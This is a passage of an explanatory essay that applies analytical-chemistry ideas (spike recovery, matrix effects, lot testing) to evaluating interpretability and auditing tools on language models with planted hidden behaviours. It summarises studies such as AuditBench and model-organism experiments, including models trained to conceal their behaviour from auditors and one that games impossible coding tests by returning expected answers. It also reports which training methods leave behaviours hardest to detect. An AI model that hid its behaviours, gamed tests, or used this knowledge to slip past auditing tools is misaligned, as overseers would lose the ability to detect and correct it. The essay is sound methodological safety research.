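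A single perfect result is weak evidence that a method is accurate, because two errors can cancel. Suppose an instrument adds 2 units to every reading and otherwise registers 80% of the analyte. A reference material with 10 units then reads 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10, an apparent recovery of 100%. A material with 5 units reads 6, or 120%, and one with 20 units reads 18, or 90%. Thorburn Burns and colleagues therefore want chemists to validate a method at several levels. If the chemist instead spikes a sample and subtracts the unspiked reading, the constant 2 units cancel and the recovery is 80% at every level, so the chemist needs a blank to notice the constant error.

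Recovery can also change with the amount added. If the first unit of a pesticide always sticks to the glassware, a blank spiked with 1 unit gives a recovery of zero, one spiked with 2 units gives 50%, and one spiked with 100 units gives 99%. A laboratory that tested only the highest amount would badly overestimate how well the method recovers traces.

A chemist can use replicates to test whether a shortfall is real. Thompson and colleagues divide the distance from full recovery by the standard uncertainty of the estimate, $|R - 1|/u_R$, and treat the shortfall as real if the result exceeds a critical value, usually around 2. A recovery of 85% with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points gives 3, so the loss counts as real. With an uncertainty of 10 points it gives 1.5, and the chemist can't rule out full recovery. Thompson and colleagues suggest using at least ten varied samples of the same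 kind of material, since one cow's liver may release a drug more readily than another's.

### Whether to correct for the loss

A chemist who knows that a method recovers 85% can divide the raw result of 4.0 units by 0.85 and report 4.7. Chemists disagree about whether to make this correction, and the choice can decide a legal case. If the limit is 4.5 units, the sample complies only if the result is left uncorrected.

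Thompson and colleagues recommend correcting results for recovery as a general rule, except when recovery is close to 100%, when regulators set a legal limit using uncorrected data, or when the method defines the quantity it measures. AOAC International, an association that publishes official analytical methods, accepted the science in the guidelines but not correction as a general policy.

The case for correcting is that a customer wants to know how much is in the sample. Two laboratories whose methods recover 60% and 90% will also report different values for the same sample unless both correct. The case against starts from the uncertainty of the correction factor, which carries over into the result:

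$$\frac{u_{\text{corr}}}{x_{\text{corr}}} = \sqrt{\left(\frac{u_x}{x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{u_R}{R}\right)^2}$$

With 3% uncertainty in the reading and 10% in the recovery, the corrected value of 4.7 has an uncertainty of about 0.5, while the raw value of 4.0 seems to have an uncertainty of only 0.12. But the 0.12 leaves out a loss the chemist knows about, so it is an uncertainty around the wrong value. I think the advocates of correction are right on this point.

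The remaining objection is that a natural residue can be harder to extract than a fresh spike, because part of it may have bound chemically to the leaf. If the method extracts 85% of the spike but only half of the natural residue, it will measure 4.0 units in a sample that contains 8.0. Correcting for 85% recovery raises the result to 4.7, which is still far too low. Thompson and colleagues advise laboratories not to compensate for bound analyte, but to state that their results cover only the "available" part.

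No source corrects interpretability results in this way, but the calculation would be simple. Suppose a tool finds 58% of planted behaviours, and auditors who use it on 100 ordinary models find a hidden behaviour in 29. Dividing 29 by 0.58 gives an estimate of 50 models with a hidden behaviour. That estimate assumes no false positives and, like the pesticide correction, assumes that natural behaviours are as easy to find as planted ones. The correction doesn't help when the tool finds nothing in a single model, because zero divided by 0.58 is still zero.

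Like the quantities covered by the exception, the expression rate is defined by the method used to measure it. Other scenarios or another judge would define a different quantity, so there is no true rate that the measured rate could underestimate.

### Where the spike goes in

Thorburn Burns and colleagues warn that a spike tests only the steps that come after it. If a chemist adds clothianidin to the vial just before injection, the recovery tests only the instrument. Adding it to the chopped leaf also tests the extraction, but not what happens to a residue over days in a living plant.

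The same rule gives an order for the places where researchers can plant an effect in a language model, although no source arranges them this way. From latest to earliest, they are the model's recorded answers, its activations, its weights (through fine-tuning) and its original training data. The comparison is a little loose, because training is part of the sample's history and not a step in the audit. But an earlier spike passes through more of the process that produces natural behaviour.

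**Recorded answers.** *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested statistical methods for finding bias against combinations of identities, using language models' ratings of 10,000 invented Indian personas on 82 questionnaire items. The methods check whether a model treats, for example, a transgender queer person differently than the sum of its separate responses to "transgender" and "queer" would predict.

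To test the methods, the researchers built *plasmode* datasets, which keep the structure of real data but contain a known truth. They rebuilt each persona's scores from the overall average, the separate effect of each identity and a residual with a random sign. This removed any interaction between identities, so the rebuilt data served as a blank. They then shifted the scores of every persona in a few chosen subgroups by a known amount.

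A common criterion flags a subgroup if it lies further from the average than either identity does alone. On the blanks, it flagged 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all false, while the researchers' method flagged 0.09. After they corrected the criterion's significance test, it rarely flagged subgroups falsely, but it recovered only 32% of the planted interactions, while their method recovered 84%.

Recovery depended on both the level and the direction of the spike. For interactions of 0.4 standard deviations, the repaired criterion detected 43% of those that pointed the same way as the separate effects and none of those at a right angle. At 0.8 standard deviations, it detected 93% and 35%, respectively. The researchers knew the added amount exactly, which is rare in this field. But they added it after the models had answered, so the recovery can't show whether the questionnaire captures how a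 model treats people.

Researchers can also add a known concept to a model's activations while it runs. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that did this by steering a model towards the concept during a prompt. The prompt explained that someone might inject concepts and asked the model to report any. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the concept before the change had influenced its text, so it can't have worked out the answer by rereading its own reply.

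A model's reports of injected concepts need a control for the disturbance itself. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injected concepts raised the probability of a "yes" by 21.1 percentage points on average, while random noise of the same size raised it by 0.24 points. This rules out a reaction to any disturbance, but a concept direction could still make a model more likely to agree with anything.

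*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes a check for a general shift towards "yes", in which researchers also asked the altered model questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. In the small models they studied, "yes" became more likely on these questions too, and this shift explained the entire rise in "yes" answers to the question about injected thoughts. A recovery calculated from those answers alone would have been an artefact.

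Researchers can also use known directions to test an outside tool. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a tool that produces texts to match a direction. A judge model then tries to pick the right concept out of ten from those texts. When given real texts about the concept instead, the judge was right about 99% of the time. This measures the accuracy of the judging step alone, so a much lower score with the tool's texts would point to a loss before that step.

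**Fine-tuning.** When researchers plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, they change the model's weights, and the model has to produce the relevant activations itself. The amount added is harder to define at this stage. The clearest evidence comes from *canaries*, invented training records that contain a secret, such as an email signed with a random four-digit code. Auditors add canaries to training data and later try to extract the codes to learn whether a model might leak private information.

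Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, measured how well models had memorised such codes with the *exposure*,

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{Y}| - \log_2 r$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible codes and $r$ is the rank of the true code when the model's probabilities put them in order. With 10,000 codes, the top rank gives an exposure of 13.3 and a rank of 5,000 gives 1. The measure can register a trace of the code even when the model never writes it.

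The number of copies was a poor measure of the dose. When the email in the training input already showed the code, models learned to copy it and often couldn't recall it after the researchers removed the code from the prompt, even after many repetitions. When the input hid the code, models could learn to recall it reliably. Canaries that appeared late in training could leave a stronger trace than earlier ones with many more copies.

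A canary's measured exposure also depended on the other canaries in the training data. In one small model, canaries that appeared twice had exposure clearly above the baseline when others appeared up to 64 times. When every canary appeared only twice, exposure fell to the baseline. A chemist would have a similar problem if the recovery of one pesticide depended on which others were in the spiking solution.

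A few groups have made known additions to a model's pre-training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights. One model in each pair was trained on an ordinary collection of text. The other was trained on the same collection plus book passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that matched the additions, so that the collection contained no unplanned copies. This design is very close to laboratory practice because it has a blank, several spike levels and a check on the background.

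Wei and colleagues found that a model memorizes a single copy of a password more strongly when the training collection is smaller. Memorization therefore depends on the password's concentration as well as the number of copies. Models could also forget text they saw only early in training.

Pre-training is expensive, but one run can hold many spikes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) put three kinds of canaries into a single run, with lengths of 1, 8 or 32 tokens and 1, 4 or 16 repetitions. All these canary experiments recover pieces of text. None of them planted a disposition, such as a concealed goal, which has no exact string to search for.

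One experiment compared an earlier and a later spike of the same behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights that makes models describe their own planted behaviours. When they planted two AuditBench behaviours after training this adapter, the models described them in 22% and 26% of replies. When the behaviours were already in the starting model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A chemist's readings would fall in much the same way if the calibration blank already contained the analyte. Two behaviours are little evidence, but the comparison is relevant because natural behaviours may well be in a model before anyone builds a tool for it.

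### Thirteen sets of tools on 56 models

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, is the fullest recovery experiment on planted behaviours. Half of its 56 models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from invented documents. Training against confession also took two forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models saw conversations rewritten to remove the confessions. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), they also saw the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO worked better. In the first version of the benchmark, it cut confessions to about 2% in document-trained models and from about 9% to 1% in conversation-trained ones.

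The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Because it took the place of the human teams in earlier auditing games, the researchers could repeat each investigation. They ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, which makes 11,648 runs. In the default configuration the agent could only chat with the model. The other twelve each added one tool:

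- Four black-box tools. The agent could force the first words of a reply, have the model write the user's next message, have it continue raw text outside the chat format, or read the results of Petri, a program that puts models through prepared scenarios.
- Three *scaffolded* versions of the first three, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once.
- Five white-box tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering.

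A run succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among the agent's ten guesses.

| Configuration | Successful runs | Difference from chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | |
| Raw text, scaffolded | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| User messages, scaffolded | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Forced first words, scaffolded | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
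| Petri | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

The chat-only result corresponds to the unspiked reading, which is subtracted before crediting the tool with any success. An agent with the best tool succeeds in 58.0% of runs, compared with 35.5% for the chat-only agent. The 22.5-point difference is about 35% of the 64.5% that the chat-only agent missed. The match with chemistry isn't exact, since the chat-only agent examines the same spiked model without the tool, while a chemist uses the same instrument on an unspiked portion. A closer equivalent would be to run the agent with the tool on the original Llama and count how often its ten guesses happen to include the behaviour.

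The white-box results depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with SFT, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. Steering towards honesty did 11 points worse than chatting on these models, so the other four tools must have gained about 11 points on average. On conversation-trained models with SFT, success was around 34% with or without white-box tools. On KTO models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

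The scaffolded tools also performed unevenly. Raw text completion reached 86.6% on document-trained models with SFT, perhaps because continuing a document resembles how those models learned the behaviour. On conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than the chat-only agent, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

These percentages are less precise than they look, because each configuration's 896 runs cover only 14 behaviours and the 16 runs on each model are far from independent. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all trained with SFT, and the white-box gains appear only among SFT models. They used only one dose per training method, so we can't tell from the results how weak a behaviour a tool could still find.

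The spike itself also needed checking. Sheshadri and colleagues found that about 11% of the KTO training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, so some models had learned to write the user's next turn. In the worst case, this happened in 66.3% of sampled replies, which fell to 0.6% after the researchers corrected the data and retrained the models. The figures above come from experiments repeated on the corrected models.

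Later users also need to check how strongly each model shows its added behaviour, because failing to find a behaviour that the model barely shows is weak evidence about the tool. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared each AuditBench model built on the smaller Qwen3-14B with the original Qwen, then selected seven to use based on how clearly they showed their behaviour.

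### What the no-tool baseline takes away

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested what a white-box tool adds. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as approving a request only if logging is off and the risk score is above 70. Each input had ten fields, and the rule used between one and four of them. An agent saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs, and had to predict the model's decisions on 90 others.

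The researchers trained a third of the models to explain their rule correctly, a third to give no explanation and a third to describe a false rule confidently. When the explanations were correct, asking the model to explain its rule worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When the explanations were missing or false, the best tools, which trace how strongly each field influences the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

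Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\text{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could reach with the given information, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

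$I$ is the information about the decision that the tool's output adds to what the agent already has. If a model will explain its rule when asked, $I$ is close to zero, and even a perfect reading of the activations can't improve the prediction. A study without a matched baseline would credit the tool with the whole result.

The lower bound of zero applies to an ideal investigator, who can always ignore useless output. Several AuditBench tools fell below zero, so the agent must have used them badly.

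### When the tool finds it and the agent doesn't

Chemists use "recovery" in two senses that help describe this problem, though the comparison again doesn't come from a source. The first is the yield of one step, which is like how often a tool's output contains evidence of the planted behaviour. The second is apparent recovery, which is closer to how often the whole investigation reaches the right answer.

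Sheshadri and colleagues measured both whether a tool's outputs contained evidence of a planted behaviour and whether the tool helped an investigator agent. For the first, a judge model that already knew the behaviour read each output without any agent involved. The tool passed on a given model if the judge rated at least 10% of its outputs as strong evidence. Tools that did well on such tests often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the *tool-to-agent gap*.

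Part of the gap comes from agents not using their tools. Agents with the raw-text tool never called it in two thirds of their runs. On the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably brought out, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Both versions give the same access to the model, so the difference comes from who writes the prompts and how many they write.

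A tool can also draw the agent away from a method that works, such as questioning the model. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as chat-only agents. They found deference to users who are wrong, a behaviour that Petri's scenarios bring out, in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat-only agents. But they found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, while chat-only agents found it in 60. Steering models towards honesty misled agents more directly, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agents investigated those faults.

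Even good evidence may not lead an agent to the right guess. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, a useful hint, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the standalone test had an easier task because it was given the behaviour and only had to recognise the evidence's connection to it.

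The introspection adapter shows a similar difference. It produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models (89%), while Shenoy and colleagues report that an agent using it succeeded in 59% of runs. The first measure is lenient because it counts one correct reply among many wrong ones as a success. An agent that doesn't know the answer has to work out which reply to believe.

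## When the rest of the sample changes the reading

When a method recovers only half of a spike, the other half may have stayed in the sample, or it may have reached the instrument without registering. In the spinach trial, most of the loss occurred at the instrument. When an interpretability tool fails on a model organism, it may likewise have misread the activations, or the behaviour may not have been in the activations it was given.

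### Ion suppression

A mass spectrometer detects only ions (charged molecules). In *electrospray*, the most common way of making them, the liquid from the chromatograph sprays out of a fine tube as charged droplets. The solvent evaporates, the droplets shrink and split, and the analyte ends up as ions in a gas. Cortese, Gigliobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Compensate for or Minimize Matrix Effects?*, explain that anything that slows one of these steps can weaken the signal. If a leaf compound leaves the chromatograph at the same time as clothianidin, fewer ions may form from the same amount of clothianidin, an effect called *ion suppression*. Other compounds can raise the signal.

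The size of the effect is hard to predict. Cortese and colleagues describe a study of 33 drugs in urine, blood plasma and city wastewater. The effect was similar for most of the drugs within any one liquid, but it differed between liquids. Six drugs gave a stronger signal in all three.

Chemists can see when suppression occurs by feeding a steady stream of analyte into the spectrometer while sending an extract of blank matrix through the chromatograph. The analyte alone should give a flat line, which dips whenever matrix compounds that suppress the signal come out. The chemist can then adjust the method so that the analyte comes out when there is less suppression, but the dips don't show how much suppression has lowered a given result.

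### Three samples that locate the loss

Matuszewski and colleagues proposed a design in 2003 that does measure the loss. The chemist prepares three samples with the same amount of analyte and records the size of the peak for each:

- **A:** the analyte in pure solvent.
- **B:** an extract of blank matrix, with the analyte added after the extraction.
- **C:** blank matrix with the analyte added before the extraction.

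Three ratios follow:

$$\text{matrix effect} = \frac{B}{A}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{C}{B}, \qquad \text{process efficiency} = \frac{C}{A}$$

Samples A and B both skip the extraction, so they differ only in the matrix that surrounds the analyte. B and C contain the same matrix, so they differ only in whether the analyte had to survive the extraction. Suppose the peaks are A = 1000, B = 700 and C = 560. Then

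$$\frac{700}{1000} = 70\%, \qquad \frac{560}{700} = 80\%, \qquad \frac{560}{1000} = 56\%$$

The matrix suppresses 30% of the signal and the extraction loses 20% of the analyte, so the final signal is 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of what it should be. A chemist who measured only A and C would know that 44% was missing but not why, because an extraction that lost 44% with no suppression would give the same two peaks. A stronger solvent would help with extraction loss but not with ion suppression.

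A matrix effect of 100% means that the matrix does not change the reading. *Multiresidue Pesticides Analysis of Vegetables in Vietnam by Ultrahigh-Performance Liquid Chromatography* accepts anything from 80% to 120%, so the 70% in the example would fail, as would the 48% for clothianidin in the spinach trial.

The design works only with uncorrected peaks. *Determination of ETN101, a novel anti-hepatic cancer agent and its two metabolites*, a study of a liver cancer drug in rats, used this design on plasma, liver, urine and faeces. The researchers added a second substance to every sample to correct for matrix effects in routine work, but they did not apply that correction here because it would have hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

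It also requires a blank matrix, which may not exist for substances the body makes itself. Chromatography Online gives the example of creatinine, which is present in everyone's urine and plasma.

### One lot is not enough

Suppression is harder to correct for when it varies from one sample to the next. If every sample of spinach suppressed the signal by exactly 30%, the chemist could divide every result by 0.70. But the same vegetable can differ between regions, and two people's blood can differ with diet, kidney function and the time since the last dose.

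Drug regulators therefore want methods tested in several independent sources of matrix, called *lots*. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline shared by regulators in many countries, sets the minimum at six. The laboratory spikes each lot at a low and a high level and measures at least three replicates of each, or at least 36 measurements in all. For each lot, the result must be within 15% of the true concentration, and the replicates must have a coefficient of variation (their standard deviation divided by their mean) of no more than 15%. ICH accepts fewer lots when the matrix is rare. It also asks for tests on samples from relevant groups of patients, such as people with liver or kidney disease, where these are available.

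The rule applies to each lot separately because an average can hide a bad lot. If five lots read 100% of the true value and the sixth reads 60%, the average is 93%, which looks fine. A patient whose blood resembles the sixth lot would still get a result 40% too low.

Matuszewski later proposed a stricter test. The chemist draws a separate calibration line for each of five lots and compares the slopes. If their coefficient of variation is no more than 3% to 4%, the differences between lots are negligible.

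### Correcting for the matrix

The spinach trial's remedy was to mix calibration standards with blank extract, which chemists call *matrix-matched calibration*. Cortese and colleagues recommend pooling blank matrix from five lots to represent the samples better. But a pool can match only the average sample, so an unusual sample will still give a wrong result.

An *isotope-labelled internal standard* corrects for the matrix's effect in each sample individually. It is a version of the analyte in which heavier isotopes replace some of the atoms, such as carbon-13 in place of ordinary carbon. It behaves almost exactly like the analyte, but the spectrometer can tell the two apart by mass. The chemist adds the same amount to every sample and calculates the ratio of the analyte's signal to the standard's. If the matrix suppresses both signals by 30%, the ratio stays the same. Adding the standard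 before extraction also corrects for losses during that step.

The method depends on the labelled and unlabelled versions leaving the chromatograph together. Deuterium (heavy hydrogen) changes a molecule's properties more than carbon-13 does, so a standard labelled with it can come out at a slightly different time, alongside different matrix compounds. ICH recommends labelled standards for mass spectrometry methods whenever possible, but they can be expensive, and for many substances they aren't sold at all.

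In *standard addition*, the chemist uses the unknown sample as its own calibration matrix. The chemist divides it into portions, adds a different known amount $a$ of analyte to each and measures the signal $y$. If the signal rises in a straight line, then

$$y = k(x_0 + a), \qquad x_0 = \frac{\text{intercept}}{\text{slope}}$$

where $x_0$ is the amount that was there at the start and $k$ is the instrument's response in this particular sample. Suppose the signal is 280 with nothing added, 630 with 5 units added and 980 with 10. The slope is 70 and the intercept is 280, so the sample held 4.0 units. In pure solvent the same instrument gives 100 per unit, and a chemist who relied on that figure would have reported 2.8.

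Standard addition doesn't need a blank, and it works however much the matrix varies between samples. But it needs more of each sample and at least two measurements per sample, which makes it too slow for most routine work. It also corrects only for matrix effects that change the slope. If something else in the sample adds a constant 70 to every reading, the intercept rises to 350 and the answer becomes 5.0. As with any spike, the added analyte may also be easier to extract than the analyte already there.

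A cruder remedy is to dilute the sample. Cortese and colleagues describe a pesticide study in which diluting plant extracts 25- to 40-fold reduced suppression from as much as 80% to less than 20%. This works only if the instrument can still detect the diluted analyte.

### Traces of the training data in unrelated text

The same question applies to language models, although no source uses the term "matrix effect" for them. A tool may give very different readings for two models that show the same behaviour equally often, because the models differ in some other way, such as how they acquired the behaviour.

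Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a single topic leaves traces throughout a model. They studied 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F. Six gave harmful advice on subjects like investing, six were trained to keep a secret word, and one showed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

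The method is simple. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 passages of ordinary text and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the middle layer. They then averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{orig}}_{i,j}\right)$$

where $h^{\text{ft}}_{i,j}$ and $h^{\text{orig}}_{i,j}$ are the activations of the two models at token $j$ of passage $i$. A model that thought about cakes only when somebody mentioned cakes would leave little about baking in this average.

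The researchers converted the average into tokens with Patchscope, a method related to the logit lens that inserts an activation into a short prompt and records which tokens the model predicts next. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and type of behaviour. Steering with the average also made the models write about the topic. For example, a steered model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

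They then gave these results to an investigator agent, which could also send five prompts to the fine-tuned model and its original. It identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results reached 39%, even with fifty prompts. An agent with the results reached 82% without sending any prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the lean and measured what happened to the model's predictions. With $P$ as the projection onto the direction $\bar\delta$, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation by

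$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

so that along this one direction the model had its original values again. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the lean were a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but about as much as it did after similar changes along unrelated directions.

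The trace is also stronger than the one ordinary training leaves. Minder and colleagues compared some of the fine-tuned models with versions from before any chat training, so the difference included everything the models had learned about being an assistant. The agent still identified the planted facts about as well, and chat training left little or no readable trace.

It's as if the chemist's bottle of clothianidin also contained a bright dye. An instrument that detected only the dye would give excellent recoveries on spiked spinach but miss any clothianidin in spinach from a field.

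Mixing other data into the fine-tuning set removed much of the trace that fine-tuning left. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents about the false facts at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 passages of ordinary text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the trace considerably. At equal numbers, the agents' average grades no longer exceeded the grade given for naming the broad topic.

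But in the small Llama model, the trace fell to the background level at the lowest ratio, and the model's belief in the false facts weakened too. The other two models showed the same trade-off to a lesser degree. A weaker spike can lower the reading even if the matrix has no effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from mixing alone. To find out, researchers would have to hold the strength of the behaviour constant.

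### Sixty-one models with matched expression rates

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They started with two small open models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b-it, each with about a billion weights, and planted three harmless behaviours: eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military.

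They used seven training methods. Six fine-tune a finished model on sample conversations, on invented documents or by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO shows the model two replies to the same prompt and trains it to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For the seventh method, *integrated DPO*, the researchers took the preference data that OLMo's developers had used, rewrote or added reply pairs so that less than 2.5% of the data favoured the behaviour, and ran that training stage again. Gemma's original data are not public, so they gave it an extra round of OLMo's preference training. Because integrated DPO has no separate fine-tuning step, it should be closer to how a model might pick up a habit by accident.

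Combining three behaviours, two starting models and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake models with the training data in a different order, and five are submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until every version of a behaviour appeared about equally often. They measured this on 435 relevant prompts, using a language model as judge. In the main set, nearly all versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. The rates were about 30% for the false cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% to 80% for submarines. The behaviours hardly ever appeared on prompts about other subjects.

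The amount of training predicted the result poorly. An OLMo model reached its rate for Italian food after training on either 224 documents or 1,632 sample conversations. The unaltered models also did not start from zero. The original OLMo mentioned submarines in 21% of its replies about military subjects.

The researchers also checked whether the behaviour was visible without any tool. An investigator that saw only ordinary replies to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about most of the models. It did fairly well on the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those out of the main results, along with the Gemma versions.

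They then tried four white-box tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main experiments, they applied all four to the difference between the planted model and an earlier version of it.

The readings varied enormously. For the OLMo submarine models, this is how much of the logit lens's probability at the last layer went to tokens related to the behaviour:

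| Training method | Expression rate | Probability on related tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sample conversations | 75.2% | 0.687 |
| Sample conversations, mixed with other data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| DPO | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| DPO, mixed with other data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |

The logit lens gave its weakest reading, about a twentieth of its strongest, on the model with the highest expression rate. ICH allows each lot's reading to deviate from the true value by up to 15%. If we treat each training method as a lot, the logit lens fails this test by a wide margin.

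Correcting for the training method, as a chemist corrects for a known matrix, would require the methods to rank in a stable order, and they mostly didn't. The order changed between behaviours and tools, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Integrated DPO was the main exception. It gave the lowest or second-lowest score with oracles and steering for every behaviour in both models, but this pattern didn't hold for the logit lens on Italian food. New training data for the same submarine behaviour also changed the readings and the order of the methods.

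Chance in training doesn't seem to explain these differences. When the researchers shuffled the data for the cake models, the readings changed much less than they did between training methods. But they tested this only on the cake facts, which most tools read poorly to begin with, so the readings had little room to change.

### Copies of a planted behaviour

The researchers also made 96 *distilled* models. In distillation, a student model trains on the replies of a teacher that already has the behaviour. Each student had a different starting model from its teacher, because models that share one can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated. Most teachers came from the trained models, and the rest had only a prompt instructing them to show the behaviour. The researchers analysed 87 students, leaving out eight whose teachers they had excluded and one that wrote incoherent text.

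The students matched their teachers' expression rates, but activation oracles found the behaviour much less often:

| Models | Success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 41.1% |
| of these, integrated DPO | 10.8% |
| Students of trained models | 16.3% |
| with a teacher trained on sample conversations | 28.9% |
| with a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| with a teacher trained by ordinary DPO | 6.0% |
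| with a teacher trained by integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data have an unnatural style that makes the teachers easy to read. A student sees only the teacher's replies, where the behaviour appears in otherwise normal text, so it doesn't pick up that style. This explanation fits the trace that Minder and colleagues found, but nobody has tested it directly. Students of prompted teachers were easier to read than the others, so distillation alone doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Some of those students also showed the behaviour on unrelated prompts, which may account for part of the difference.

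The results on mixing contradict Minder and colleagues most directly. In eight comparisons of OLMo models using activation oracles, adding unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Where the logit lens gave readings above the background, they did tend to be lower on mixed models, as in the submarine table. Among the students, mixing lowered the oracle's success by 17.4 percentage points when the teacher had learned from conversations and raised it by 9.8 when the teacher had learned from documents.

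The matched expression rates may explain part of the disagreement, because some of the drop in the earlier experiment coincided with weaker planted facts. The amount of training also differed. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 documents for each behaviour, while the OLMo cake model without mixing needed only 960. Training on so few documents may leave less of a trace for mixing to remove. The newer study's mixing data was also flawed, because about 36% of the collection used for conversations and DPO consisted of duplicates.

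Two models matched on how often they mention submarines can still differ in how insistently they do it, and Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't capture this. Some of what looks like a matrix effect could therefore be a difference in dose. AuditBench didn't match expression rates, so the differences it found between training methods are even harder to interpret.

A low score on unrelated text could be correct. The oracles read activations from prompts that had nothing to do with cakes, food or the military, and a model that represents submarines only when the subject is military would not represent them there. A side experiment with sparse autoencoders on Gemma models gives this some support. With general prompts, only one of twelve models gave a reading above the background, but all five submarine models did with prompts on military subjects that didn't mention submarines.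 The evidence is thin, because the Italian-food models showed no such clear change. Still, it suggests that a test on unrelated text partly measures how far a behaviour has spread beyond its usual setting.

These results come from models with about a billion weights and from harmless behaviours. Larger models might represent a behaviour like deception quite differently. Integrated DPO also changes only one late stage of training, and Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect. The exact percentages may not carry over, but one clear case of the same behaviour giving very different readings is enough to warn against trusting a result from a single kind of model organism.

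Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models from many training methods, including distilled ones, and reporting matched expression rates. This resembles ICH's rule on lots. An equivalent of the internal standard looks less promising. A researcher could plant a second, harmless behaviour in every model and report the ratio of the two readings, but the ratio is useful only if the training method affects both readings in the same way. The order of the training methods changes from one behaviour to the next, which suggests that it doesn't.

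### A three-sample test for language models

When an activation oracle fails to find a planted behaviour, the context may have masked a signal that was there, or the behaviour may never have reached the layer that the oracle reads. The A, B, C design could separate these cases, though the approach suggested below has not been tried in any of the sources.

The researcher first needs something to add, which can be a vector $v$ that stands for the behaviour at the chosen layer. One way to get it is to run the original model with and without an instruction to behave that way and subtract the activations. Because no fine-tuning is involved, $v$ can't contain the trace that Minder and colleagues found. The three samples are then:

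- **A:** the researcher gives the oracle $v$ alone.
- **B:** the original model processes a relevant text, the researcher adds $v$ to its activations at that layer, and the oracle reads the sum.
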